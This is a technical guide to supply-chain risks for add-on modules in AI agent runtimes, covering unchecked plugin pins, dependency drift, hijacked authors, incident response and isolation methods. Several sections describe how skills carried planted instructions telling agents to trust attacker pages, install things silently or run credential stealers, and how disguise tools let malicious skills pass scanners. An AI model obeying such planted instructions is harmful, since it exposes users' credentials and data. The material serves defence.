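The word "trusted" in "trusted module" describes the power the code receives, not its quality. An earlier version of Zhang's paper states that the runtime "does not make trusted Python Runtime Modules safe to load from untrusted authors".

Loading a module gives its author's code almost everything that a login to the server, under the runtime's account, would give the author. Operators can therefore judge a module by asking whether they would give its author that login. They may well give it to a colleague who already administers the server, but almost certainly not to a stranger whose module has a good description and many downloads. If they would not, they should run the code in a separate process or virtual machine, or do without it.

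## How an accepted component becomes something else

An operator who accepts a startup module decides to load one particular version, and should keep an acceptance record of that decision with a hash of the code it covers. The decision can still go wrong. The runtime may load code other than the recorded version, the module may fetch something new after the review, the reviewer may have missed something, or the author may not be who the operator thinks. The documented cases involve skills, plugins and other add-ons for agents. Applying them to startup modules is an inference, but a fairly safe one, because operators download, pin and update startup modules in much the same way. A bad startup module would probably do more damage than a bad skill, because a runtime can refuse a skill's requests but can't confine a startup module.

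### A pin that nobody checked

Coding agents such as Claude Code install plugins from marketplaces. To stop a plugin from changing after review, a marketplace pins it to one snapshot of its code, identified by a 40-character Git commit hash. The agent should then install exactly the code the marketplace reviewed.

In September 2026 the security company AIR published a flaw, Plugin4Shell, in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI handled these pins. The four agents requested the pinned snapshot but never checked what they received (Constantin, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*).

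An agent that pins a plugin to a Git commit needs to check which commit it installed, because Git can look up code by name as well as by hash. If a branch, which is a named line of development, has a name that looks exactly like a commit hash, Git prefers the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore supply different code while the agent reported a clean install at the pinned commit. Gemini CLI had a different naming confusion with the same result. The missing check takes one line of code. After fetching, the agent looks up which commit is on the disk and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

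Automatic updates spread the problem to plugins people had already installed. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the unchecked step, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*. When a marketplace approved a new version and moved the pin, the substituted code could reach every existing user without a click. Users who installed only reviewed and pinned plugins were equally exposed.

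AIR found the flaw in May and told the four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and will not fix the flaw there. Google advises users to move to Antigravity, a newer agent that doesn't use this pinning system.

Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix for Copilot when AIR published. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub says its platform prevents anyone from creating a branch or tag that imitates a commit hash. AIR replies that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere, and it names Bitbucket as a host that allows such names. GitHub's answer is a good one for plugins hosted on GitHub. For other plugins, the guarantee depends on the hosting company's naming rules, so that company becomes part of the trusted computing base.

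AIR has a commercial reason to stress the danger, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter and says that customers using them were not affected. But Anthropic and OpenAI both released fixes, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also says it proved the full attack "end to end", from taking over a repository to reaching its users, but it demonstrated the takeover and the pin bypass separately.

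The corresponding rule for a startup module is to verify it after fetching. The operator hashes the files that arrived, compares the result with the hash in the acceptance record, and refuses to load the files if the two differ. Agent libOS makes a similar comparison when it loads a module. The comparison is reliable only if the recorded hash comes from the same copy the reviewer read. An operator who reviews a module on a website, then fetches it with Git and records the hash of whatever arrives, could record an attacker's code as accepted.

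### A pin that covers too little

Even a version pin that works may cover only part of a component's code. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server on an administrator's computer at the security company Corelight. The settings specified one release and nobody changed them, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the library that handles encryption.

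The assistants on that computer started their servers with a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it. One project had published a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every dependency, but the launcher ignored it. Each time the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it installed whatever versions the public package index offered. Its cache held 19 different builds of a single release, about one every two days.

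If a runtime that depends on LiteLLM had rebuilt its environment every two days in this way, it would have had about a 6% chance of fetching the malicious version 1.82.8, which was available for less than three hours. That is a considerable risk from a single incident, especially for an operator who believes the code cannot change.

Corelight then froze five servers by pinning each to a commit, installing it once from a lock file with hashes, starting it directly instead of through the launcher, and switching off update checks. Over the next two weeks the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time. This is one company's test over a short period, but the method is ordinary and would probably work the same way elsewhere.

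This case applies more directly than most to startup modules written in Python, because they use the same packaging tools. The acceptance record needs a hash for the module and each of its dependencies, and the runtime should start from the installed copy without contacting a package index.

### Content that changes after the review

In June 2026 AIR published an experiment with a skill it had built to test marketplace reviews. AIR presented the skill as a way to design a web page using a real Google tool. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) shows that the skill contained instructions for the agent to read the tool's online documentation, treat it as the "ground truth", and install anything missing without bothering the user. The documentation link led to a site that AIR controlled.

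In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, marked the skill as safe. AIR then changed the page the skill linked to. The new instructions were harmless by design and collected only the user's email address, but a real attacker could have told the agent to install anything.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism, because the figure comes only from AIR, which was about to launch a managed marketplace. Hoppe examined the traces on GitHub and found no malicious line in the skill file, which was still publicly available in September. His check supports AIR's account of the method but can't confirm the number of agents.

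Hoppe also points out that the instructions are what a competent author would write for a new and changing tool. Only the address was wrong. A reviewer could have caught the error by checking who owned the site, but not by reading the skill more carefully.

The hash of the skill would have matched throughout, because a hash covers only the files used to calculate it. A startup module's author could exploit the same gap. For example, the support agent's ticketing module might download a settings file from its author's server each morning. If that file can set the address that receives customers' messages, the author can redirect them at any time without changing the module. The operator should therefore list everything a module fetches while running, and copy into the accepted version anything that could change what the module does.

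Attackers have also changed the skills themselves after people began to install them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a campaign on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel. On 2 July 2026 an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into an account with a similar name. The registry listed the copied skills from 5 July, when they were still identical to the originals. On 11 July the attacker added a setup document with instructions for agents to download and run a credential-stealing program.

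The main skill files still described legitimate work. The harmful command was in the separate setup document, which an agent would open only when it needed to install Paperclip. The skills also referred to one another, so a skill that contained nothing harmful could lead an agent to that document. A reviewer who read only the main file of each skill would have missed the command.

By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills. One person could account for many of these, because the registry counts installs rather than unique users, and Zenity Labs added up the counts for several skills that shared a repository. The total also includes installs from before 11 July, when the skills were still clean. Zenity Labs does not know how many people were harmed.

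The same attacker published two Python packages on PyPI, and these resemble a startup module more than any skill does. The first, published on 13 July, searched for credentials when a program imported one of its files. Researchers reported it in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed on the registry for three weeks. Python packages seem to get much faster scrutiny than skills at present. A startup module that an author sends directly to an operator, or publishes only in a Git repository, may get no scrutiny.

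The second package also shows why a reviewer must read the right copy of the code. Its public source was harmless, but the attacker had uploaded a different, malicious file by hand, and an automated process published that file on PyPI. A signed statement that the process had published the package could have been accurate, and a reviewer who read the public source would still have missed the malicious code. The operator should review the file the runtime will load, even if that means unpacking it, and repeat the review for every version, because the number of earlier installs is very weak evidence about the current one.

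### Hostile code that a scanner misses

An operator with little time may run a scanner instead of reading the code. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well skill scanners work against an author who tries to evade them. They used a tool they call SkillCloak to disguise 1,613 malicious skills from an archive of the ClawHub marketplace without changing what the skills do.

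SkillCloak can rewrite the suspicious parts of a skill so that they look different but have the same effect. It can also pack the harmful part into a place the scanner doesn't examine, and the skill restores that part when an agent runs the skill. Packing evaded each of the eight scanners more than 90% of the time. Rewriting evaded most of the scanners that rely on fixed rules more than 80% of the time, and it evaded a scanner that combines rules with a language model 96% of the time. The disguised skills still did their advertised jobs in Codex and Claude Code about as well as before.

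The test assumes that the attacker can read the scanner's rules, which is realistic because all of these scanners are open source. The sample of 1,613 skills is less certain. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* notes that some detector had already flagged each of them, and Ji and colleagues call the labels noisy and partly circular. The results therefore show that a skill's author can make a warning disappear, which is the important point for an operator. They do not show what share of malicious skills scanners normally catch.

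Ji and colleagues also built a detector, SkillDetonate, that runs a skill in a sandbox and monitors its effects. When the skill requests a sensitive file, the detector supplies a marker in place of the real secret and tracks the marker through files, programs and the agent's text. If the marker is being sent to an unapproved address, the detector reports a theft, regardless of how the code looks. It also reports writes to places the skill should not change.

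The SkillDetonate detector caught 97% of synthetic attacks, with false alarms on 2% of harmless skills. It caught 87% of real malicious skills, and disguising them made little difference. By comparison, rewriting the real skills cut the detection rate of Cisco's scanner from 99% to 10%. The 87% covers only the 622 skills, out of 703, whose effects the researchers could reproduce in their sandbox. Counting the other 81 as misses would lower the rate to about 77%.

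Most of the misses happened because the agent read the harmful instruction but didn't follow it, so there was nothing to observe. In other cases, the attack needed an account or an outside service that the sandbox lacked. Testing a startup module would avoid the most common problem, since Python runs the module's code without depending on a model to follow an instruction. But the module could check whether it was being tested, or wait a month before doing anything. Ji and colleagues accept that no such test can observe every behaviour that an attacker has made conditional.

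Suppose one component in a hundred is hostile, and a detector catches 87% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 components, it would pass about 9,700 harmless ones and 13 hostile ones, so a pass would lower the chance that a component is hostile from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 750. That improvement is worth two and a half minutes of testing per component, but a pass is still a poor reason to give a stranger's code full control of the runtime. The odds are worse if the author designed the code to pass.

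The researchers conclude that scanning the source is "hygiene, not a trust gate". An operator can reasonably reject a startup module that fails a scan or a sandbox test, but shouldn't accept one just because it passes. They also suggest recording a component's hash when scanning it and checking the hash again before each run, which catches a component that unpacks hidden files into its own folder.

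### An author who has been replaced

Operators usually accept a module partly because they know who wrote it. That reason no longer holds if someone else takes over the project. AIR reports that it found 925 skills in active use that had been hijacked from their original maintainers, and that these reached 134,000 agents. Both figures are AIR's own. Even if they are several times too high, the users of a hijacked skill would have had a sound reason to trust it when they installed it, and a later version would have received the same trust without good reason.

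An operator should treat a new maintainer of a startup module as a new author and decide afresh whether to accept the module, even when the handover is friendly, such as when a tired volunteer passes the project to a helpful stranger or a company buys it. To notice the change, the operator has to record which accounts could publish the accepted version and compare that record with the current list before considering an update.

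The list won't change if an attacker steals the maintainer's login. *AI Skills 暗藏木馬！駭客竊取憑證、487個GitHub儲存庫遭波及* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a campaign that AIR reported on 26 November and named TrojanPony. Attackers hid malware in imitations of popular coding skills, stole developers' credentials, and used them to infect other software projects. According to the headline, 487 GitHub repositories were affected. The owners of those projects may have been honest, like LiteLLM's maintainers.

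For a module with this much power, it is worth asking the author to confirm each new release and its hash through a separate channel, such as a phone number the operator already has. The check takes a few minutes, and an attacker who has only the author's publishing account can't answer the call.

### An author nobody can identify

Some components have no identifiable author to begin with. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox Security, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. It found a source owner for 93% of packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, but for only 70% of MCP servers. It also found that 67% of the MCP servers ran on infrastructure the publisher controls, where nobody else can verify which code is running. The publisher can change such a server at any time, and users have no file they can hash to detect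 the change.

Ox also reports that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, presumably meaning 82% of the components it had flagged, since most MCP servers are not malicious. If the figure is right, comparing a new version with the previous one would miss most attacks, because those components never had a clean version. Re-accepting a component at each update protects against a good one that turns bad, but the original acceptance matters at least as much.

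A name that looks familiar may also belong to someone else. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* (2026) describes a campaign of about 7,600 malicious repositories, as counted by the security company Island. More than 800 of them posed as skills or MCP servers, and one account name differed by a single character from a well-known developer's. Island asked three AI assistants to find free tools, and all three brought up repositories from the campaign. Gemini and ChatGPT recommended the same malicious one as their first choice.

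These assistants were looking for skills and MCP servers, but nothing suggests that they would be better at choosing startup modules. An operator can let an agent list candidates, but should confirm each module's author and address independently. If nobody can establish who wrote a module, the operator shouldn't load it.

### Updates

The operator should turn off automatic updates for every component in the trusted computing base, including the startup modules and their dependencies. An automatic update lets whoever controls the next release decide what runs, and the operator's earlier review does not cover that release.

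Freezing a component also preserves its known flaws. When Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 of the packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them mattered for security. With Plugin4Shell, switching off automatic plugin updates closed one route for the attack, but users still had to update Claude Code or Codex to get the missing check.

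A good compromise is to automate update notifications but install the updates manually. James Lagermann, who ran the tests at Corelight, told Help Net Security that he checks the servers he maintains for vulnerabilities every night, and if he finds one, he updates the server the next morning and records the change. An operator of a small runtime could do much the same with its startup modules.

Every new version needs a new acceptance. If the author is unchanged, the reviewer can concentrate on what differs between the two versions, including their dependencies. A three-line correction may take ten minutes to review, but a release that rewrites half the module, adds a network address or brings in a new library deserves a full review. The operator then records the new hashes and keeps the old version in case the new one has to be removed.

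Urgent security fixes are harder to handle, since leaving a known flaw in place may be more dangerous than hurrying the review. Disabling the module while someone reads the change can help when the agent can work without it for a while, as the support agent can without its ticketing system for an afternoon.

### When an accepted module proves hostile

Suppose the company learns that the ticketing module version it has run since March sends data to an attacker. Uninstalling the module isn't enough, because it could already have changed almost anything the runtime's account could change.

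For the skills.sh campaign, Zenity Labs advises treating the agent and its host as compromised if the malicious program ran, and otherwise investigating further. It is easier to tell whether a startup module's code ran, because loading the module runs it. If the runtime ever loaded the hostile version, the company should assume that the agent and its host are compromised.

The first step is to disconnect the machine from the network so that the module can't send more data or receive new instructions. Someone should copy the disk before changing anything, because the copy may show what happened. It may not contain the attacker's program, since the one in the skills.sh campaign deleted itself after running.

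The company then uses a different, clean machine to revoke every credential the runtime's process could reach. These include the ticketing password, the keys for the model's hosting company and the mail service, any login to the customer database, and every key or token in a file the runtime's account could open. The list may be longer than expected, since the program from the skills.sh campaign searched 127 locations for credentials on Linux and macOS, including the settings of AI coding tools.

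Changing passwords won't end a session that an attacker has already stolen. Oleg Zaytsev, a researcher at Island, told Help Net Security that victims of this kind of malware should also revoke active browser sessions, access tokens, and the permissions they have granted to other applications. The company shouldn't put the new credentials on the old machine, where the module could steal them too.

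The company also needs to rebuild the host from installation media or a known-clean image. The module could have left a startup file in the Python environment, altered the runtime's own code or scheduled a program to run later, and a search might miss these changes. If the runtime's account had administrator rights, or the module could have gained them, the operating system can't be trusted either. Removing the module from a public registry doesn't remove it from machines that already have it. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* makes the same point about malicious skills.

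The module could have changed the runtime's database by adding a capability for an agent, altering the list of cleared recipients, or deleting the audit entries that would have revealed either change. Copying the database to the new host may copy the attacker's permissions too. It is safer to re-enter the permissions from the operator's written policy, or to restore a backup from before the module was first loaded. Agent images, checkpoints and skills saved after the module was loaded are also suspect, because a later agent could start from them.

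To find out what the attacker did, the company should look at records the module couldn't alter. The network firewall may show connections to an unfamiliar address, and the mail service and the model's hosting company keep their own logs of how someone used the credentials. If the runtime held a login for a code repository or a package registry, the company should check everything published from that account since March, because the attacker may have used it to infect other people, as in the TrojanPony campaign. Unless outside records show otherwise, the company should assume the attacker has every customer record and saved prompt the process could read.

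Before the new host starts work, the operator should review every other module from the same author, and whatever led the operator to accept the hostile one. If someone stole the author's account, the author may still be trustworthy, and an earlier version may be safe to use after another review. If the author wrote the hostile code deliberately, none of their modules should go back into the runtime.

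## Running code from an author who is not trusted

Suppose the support company wants its agent to check whether a customer's product is still under warranty. Customers attach receipts as PDFs, and a public Python package can find the purchase date. The package works well and comes with a startup module for the company's runtime, but nobody can establish who wrote the package, so the operator shouldn't load the module.

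The operator can do without the function and have a staff member read the date from each receipt, which is reasonable for twenty receipts a day.

The company's programmers can also write a replacement, which is often the best choice for a small function. It helps less here because the replacement needs a library for reading PDF files, which may bring thousands of lines of other people's code into the runtime's process. A language model could write the replacement quickly, but a competent person would still have to review it, because code loaded as a startup module has the same power no matter who wrote it.

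The third option is to run the package outside the runtime's process and exchange messages with it through a narrow interface. For code that needs stronger isolation than Agent libOS provides, Zhang recommends containers, WebAssembly, microVMs or remote services.

### Forms of isolation

*SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, classifies isolation methods by where the boundary lies. The code may share the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), run inside a language's runtime, or have a separate kernel. The paper also reports, on anecdotal evidence, that most users of coding agents run them without a sandbox.

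The start-up time for agentOS in this table comes from Rivet's *Benchmarks*. The others come from Wang and Zheng's *Sandlock* (2026), except the first. That figure is their 6-millisecond start-up time with the sandbox, minus the 5 milliseconds the sandbox adds.

| Form of isolation | What separates the code from the runtime | What the operator must trust | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
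| Separate process, same account | Separate memory | The code's author | 1 ms |
| Separate process, restricted | Account permissions or rules in the kernel | The host's kernel and the rules | 6 ms (Sandlock) |
| Container | Its own view of files, processes and the network | The host's kernel, the container software and its settings | 300 ms (Docker) |
| WebAssembly or V8 isolate | An engine that gives the code no direct access to the operating system | The engine and every function the host offers to the code | 5 ms (agentOS) |
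| MicroVM | Its own kernel on simulated hardware | The virtual machine software and the host's kernel | 100 ms (Firecracker) |

### Separate processes

If the receipt reader runs in its own process, it can't overwrite a permission check in the runtime's memory. But if that process runs under the runtime's account, it can open every file the runtime can, including the database of capabilities if the runtime uses SQLite. It may also be able to open the runtime's source code, which it could alter to change what the runtime loads at the next start. The author therefore remains part of the trusted computing base.

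Local MCP servers in Agent libOS run without a sandbox, as Zhang acknowledges. The operator fixes the command that starts the server, its environment settings, and limits on time and message size. Before each call, the runtime checks that the server's registration hasn't changed. These controls determine which requests reach the server and how much it can send back, but they don't limit what the server does on the machine.

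An operator can improve on this without changing Agent libOS, because the operator supplies the start command and can have it launch the server inside a container or microVM. A server on another company's machine can't access the runtime's files either, but whoever runs that server sees everything the agent sends it.

NemoClaw has the same weakness inside a sandbox. In its managed mode, the supervisor, the agent's gateway service and the agent all run under one user account. NVIDIA's checks on process identity prevent its controller from stopping the wrong process by accident. According to NVIDIA, the controller can't prove where a process came from if the agent is malicious, presumably because the agent could imitate or interfere with the real gateway. The sandbox around all three still protects the host.

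NemoClaw's direct mode uses separate accounts for the supervisor, gateway and agent. NVIDIA plans to remove the shared-account arrangement once the underlying sandbox platform provides either a root-owned supervisor or a separate account for the gateway.

Giving the receipt reader its own account is an easy improvement. File permissions then protect the database and the runtime's code, and ordinary Python packages still run at full speed. But a normal account can usually connect to the internet and read many shared files, so the operator has to restrict both.

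Wang and Zheng's Sandlock restricts a program without needing a new account or administrator rights. It uses Landlock, a Linux feature that confines a program to listed folders and network ports, and seccomp, which limits the requests a program can make to the kernel. A small supervising program handles decisions that depend on details known only at run time, such as the destination of a connection. Sandlock needs Linux 6.12 or later and will not start on older versions, which is safer than silently applying weaker rules. In preliminary tests on one workstation, the Redis database ran as fast inside Sandlock as outside it. Wang works for the company that develops the tool.

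All of this depends on the host's kernel, but Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) lists 14 routes by which attackers have gained extra privileges or escaped from containers. One is `io_uring`, a fast input/output interface, for which the paper cites three flaws from 2023 and 2024. If the receipt reader can reach such a kernel flaw, whoever wrote the receipt reader may be able to take over the host despite every file permission.

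### Containers

A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. In May 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five sandbox products on one Linux server, each with its default settings. Their threat model fits the receipt reader well because it assumes that operators run untrusted code on their own machines.

Daytona, the only container product tested, reported the same kernel version inside the container as on the host. Ten of 28 checks for information about the host found some, including the serial numbers of its disks. This information helps an attacker identify the machine and choose a kernel flaw to exploit, though it doesn't itself let code escape.

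How well a container protects the host depends heavily on its settings. Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, which turns off Docker's default seccomp filter and another standard protection. An operator can't restore them without changing Daytona's source code. Daytona's results show how much a product can weaken a container, but they don't apply to every container, since an ordinary Docker container keeps the filter.

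Containers have also failed because of bugs in `runc`, a program that starts them. Flaws published in 2019 and 2024 let code in a container reach the host's files. An operator who uses containers needs to install security fixes promptly and avoid sharing sensitive host folders with the container. The advantage of containers is that most Linux programs and Python packages run in them without modification.

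gVisor reduces the code's contact with the host's kernel by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the two. Only two of the 28 checks found host information there. Wang and Zheng say that gVisor is slower and less compatible with some tools for building software, and they put its start-up time at about 200 milliseconds.

### WebAssembly and V8 isolates

WebAssembly is an instruction format for programs that can use only their own block of memory and the functions their host supplies. A program can't open files, for example, unless the host supplies a function for doing so. A V8 isolate is a separate instance of Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its own objects and no built-in access to files or the network.

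agentOS combines the two and treats everything inside as hostile. The code can reach files, processes and the network only through Rivet's "kernel", which is part of the sidecar program and separate from the host's own kernel. Network access is off by default. The filesystem exists only in memory, and host folders appear in it only if the developer adds them, normally as read-only.

The operator must then trust the engine. Attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in V8 against Chrome users, which is partly why Chrome also confines the process that contains the engine. In agentOS, several virtual machines may share one sidecar process, so code that escaped its isolate through a flaw in V8 could end up in the process that enforces the rules for all of them. Rivet's promise that an escape attempt affects only one virtual machine therefore depends on V8 keeping code inside its isolate.

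Code in an isolate may also infer secrets by timing operations, as in the Spectre attacks on processors. To make this harder, agentOS by default freezes its precise clocks during a run and removes a shared-memory feature. Rivet advises developers to run the host program in an already hardened environment, and warns that agentOS is in beta and still under security review. That warning is a good reason to add a second barrier when running a stranger's code, such as a restricted account for the host program.

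The main practical drawback is compatibility. Python can run in WebAssembly through Pyodide, a version of the standard interpreter. NVIDIA's *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* says that many packages with compiled parts are available for Pyodide, but the operator would have to check that the PDF library is one of them. NVIDIA also gives an example of malicious code that fails because a library it needs is missing. This protection is accidental, and an attacker who knows which libraries are available can avoid it by using those.

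Some programs need a full Linux system. Rivet's *Introducing agentOS* (2026) gives web browsers, compilation and desktop automation as examples, and agentOS can start a full sandbox for them. The operator then has to trust that sandbox as well.

### MicroVMs

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. If the receipt reader takes over that kernel, it still can't reach the host without exploiting a flaw in the software that simulates the hardware or in the host kernel's support for virtual machines.

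This leaves an attacker much less to work with. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, Firecracker, the microVM software in the product E2B, made 13 kinds of request to the host's kernel with both a light program and a heavier Python program. The container software made 57 kinds with the light program and 62 with the heavier one. Two of the three microVM products disclosed nothing in the 28 checks, and the third disclosed only the processor's model name.

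The third product, Arrakis, had a more serious weakness. Its default image lets an ordinary program inside the microVM use the kernel's interface for creating virtual machines, which gives hostile code more to attack. The researchers confirmed that the interface responds, but they did not create a virtual machine or attempt an escape.

Old versions can also undo the advantage. Developers of isolation software typically release a fix on the day they disclose a flaw, but products that include the software may not adopt the fix for a long time. Arrakis had last updated its virtual machine software in February 2025, more than 15 months before the study. The default version for customers who run E2B themselves was 399 days old. An operator should therefore check which version a product installs and how often that version changes.

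A lack of published vulnerabilities can also be misleading. Microsandbox, the remaining microVM product, relies on software that has none, but its developers do no continuous automated testing for flaws and no academic study has examined it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore treat its safety as unmeasured. They also exclude timing attacks from the whole comparison and decline to rank the products overall.

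A microVM with up-to-date software and no network access is the best general choice for running code from an unknown author. It runs most Linux software, and an attacker normally has to break through more than one layer to escape. However, it requires a machine that supports virtualisation and takes more work to set up. NVIDIA calls the approach "resource and engineering intensive".

### How much start-up time matters

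Published speed comparisons depend heavily on the baseline. Rivet's *Benchmarks* gives a median start-up time of 4.8 milliseconds for agentOS and 440 for E2B, a ratio of about 92. Rivet's *Give agents an operating system as a library* compares the same 4.8 milliseconds with 1,270 for an unnamed sandbox, for an advertised ratio of 265.

Rivet's *Performance* shows that the agentOS tests ran on a desktop computer. E2B is a hosted service, so its time probably includes internet communication. LogRocket measured 717 milliseconds to create an E2B sandbox and 2,824 milliseconds for Blaxel, the slowest service it reports. Compared with Wang and Zheng's 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, agentOS's advantage falls to about 21 times, though the two figures come from different machines. Rivet also timed a minimal shell command, while a Python program has to load its libraries as well.

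*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes slow starts to the difficulty of fitting everything an agent's code might need into one small saved image. Its system prepares several smaller images, each suited to some of the programs, and starts 3 to 22 times faster than existing approaches with the same storage. The receipt reader is an easier case because the operator knows in advance which packages it needs and can prepare a single image.

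These differences matter little to the support agent. The language model may take several seconds to write an email reply, so even 300 milliseconds per receipt is acceptable. The operator should choose the isolation method based on strength, not speed, and start a fresh copy of the reader for every receipt. Keeping one copy running would save time, but hostile code could then keep a copy of one customer's receipt while processing the next.

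### What the interface should pass

Isolation limits what the code can reach on its own, but the operator can undo much of that protection by giving the code too much access through the interface. For example, if the operator puts the company's mail password in a microVM, the microVM still protects the host's files, but the code inside can read the mail.

The receipt reader needs only the PDF file, but other functions need more. An isolated version of the ticketing module, for example, has to create tickets on a server that requires a password. The operator can keep the password in the runtime and offer the module one function, `create_ticket`, which takes a customer number and a short description. A hostile module could then create false tickets, but it couldn't steal the password or read other people's tickets. The functions that a developer exposes to an agent in agentOS can work this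 way.

A general function for sending web requests would be a poor substitute, even with a list of permitted addresses. Wang and Zheng point out that an attacker's service may share an address with a legitimate one. For instance, a program allowed to connect to a file-sharing company can upload data to the attacker's account there. Sandlock can restrict requests by method, host and path, but it can do this for encrypted connections only if the program accepts a certificate that lets Sandlock read the traffic.

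If a function needs both private data and a network connection, the operator may be able to split it into two isolated programs. The first reads the data without network access and produces a small result, and the second sends that result without access to the original data. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock to support such stages, each with its own permissions.

The interface also has to keep data separate from code. If the operator's program inserts a customer's text into a Python script and runs it, the customer may be able to write text that Python executes. Rivet's *Introducing agentOS Execution API for JavaScript and Python* (2026) describes an `inputs` option that avoids this by passing values to the code as objects.

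The danger is greater when data passes from the receipt reader back to the runtime. Loading data in Python's `pickle` format, a common way to save objects, can run code. If the runtime accepted a pickled answer from the receipt reader, the author could run code in the runtime's process after all. A plain date or a short JSON message is much safer.

The reader's output is still untrusted data. If the reader returned the receipt's full text, the author could add instructions for the language model. A false purchase date could lead the agent to refuse a valid warranty claim. The interface can reject a future date, but it can't check whether a plausible date matches the receipt.

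### The same function in both forms

As a startup module, the receipt reader takes very little code. This example leaves out the details of any particular runtime:

```python
# Runs inside the runtime's process
from receipts import purchase_date    # the unknown author's package

def register(runtime):
    runtime.add_tool("purchase_date", purchase_date)
```

The first line already gives the author control, because importing the package runs its code. In the isolated form, the package stays in a microVM and the operator writes the function that the runtime loads:

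```python
# Runs inside the runtime's process; the operator wrote it
from datetime import date
from isolation import run_isolated

def purchase_date(pdf):
    if len(pdf) > 5_000_000:
        raise ValueError("receipt too large")
    answer = run_isolated("receipt-reader", pdf,
                          seconds=10, max_bytes=10)
    bought = date.fromisoformat(answer.decode("ascii"))
    if not date(2000, 1, 1) <= bought <= date.today():
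        raise ValueError("impossible purchase date")
    return bought

def register(runtime):
    runtime.add_tool("purchase_date", purchase_date)
```

Here `run_isolated` stands for whatever starts the microVM. It must start a fresh one each time, give it no network access or host folders, and stop it after ten seconds. It must also stop reading the output after ten bytes, because hostile code could otherwise send enough to exhaust the runtime's memory. Ten bytes are enough for a date such as `2026-03-14`.

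Receipts contain names and addresses, so the relevant property is that customer records reach no outsider. For that property, the change affects the trusted computing base as follows:

| Component | As a startup module | As an isolated service |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the receipt reader, and anyone who can publish in the author's name | Trusted | Not trusted |
| PDF library and the package's other dependencies | Trusted | Not trusted |
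| Runtime, its Python interpreter and the host's operating system | Trusted | Trusted |
| Operator's interface code | Not present | Trusted |
| MicroVM software, the program that starts it, and their settings | Not present | Trusted |
| Kernel inside the microVM | Not present | Not trusted |

Isolating the code removes its author from the list of what the operator must trust and adds the isolation layer and the interface code. The list isn't much shorter, but the operator can vet the new items in ways that aren't possible with an unknown author, by reviewing a dozen lines of interface code in an afternoon and choosing microVM software from an established project.

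Even the date can carry about 13 bits of information, because nearly 10,000 dates are possible between 2000 and 2026. If the company kept one copy of the reader running, the reader's author could email receipts to the company and recover an earlier customer's details from the purchase dates in the replies, a few bits at a time. A fresh microVM for each receipt blocks this, because the copy that reads the author's receipt has never held anyone else's.

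However, if the company promises to decide every warranty claim correctly, it is still trusting the author, because the decision depends on the date, which nobody checks. A staff member could check the receipt whenever the agent is about to refuse a claim. That would protect customers from wrongful refusals, but the company might still accept some claims it should have refused.

### Functions that resist the move

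The receipt reader is easy to isolate because it needs one file and returns one small answer. Some startup modules, however, help decide what the runtime does. Suppose a module adds a permission check, and the operator moves it to a microVM. The runtime sends the module a description of each request and waits for "allow" or "refuse". The module can no longer alter the runtime's memory, but its author could still write it to return "allow" for requests that should be refused. The operator therefore has to trust the author for as long as that answer can grant permission.

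The operator can restrict the module so that it can only refuse, much as Zhang does with classifiers. A module restricted this way can serve as an extra check but can't replace the main one.

Provider modules are harder to classify because their classification depends on the effect they carry out. A file provider could run in a container that holds only the agent's workspace. The container would prevent writes elsewhere, so operators would not have to trust the provider's author for that property. The provider could still write the wrong contents to a file inside the workspace.

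A mail provider module that makes its own connections can send a second copy of each message to its author. The operator could let the module format the message while trusted code checks the recipient and handles delivery, but the most sensitive part of the provider would then be the operator's own code. Zhang notes that even complete runtime records of an operation don't prove that the provider behaved honestly.

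A recovery hook helps the runtime decide what happened to an interrupted action, such as a payment. Even in a microVM, the hook can report the wrong outcome. To avoid relying on its report, the operator can have trusted code check the payment's status directly with the payment company.

Startup hooks that rearrange the runtime's own objects are the least suitable for isolation, because an interface that let an isolated program make the same changes would give its author nearly as much power as loading the module. An operator who needs such a hook has to either write it in-house or accept it from an author the company would trust with a login to the server.
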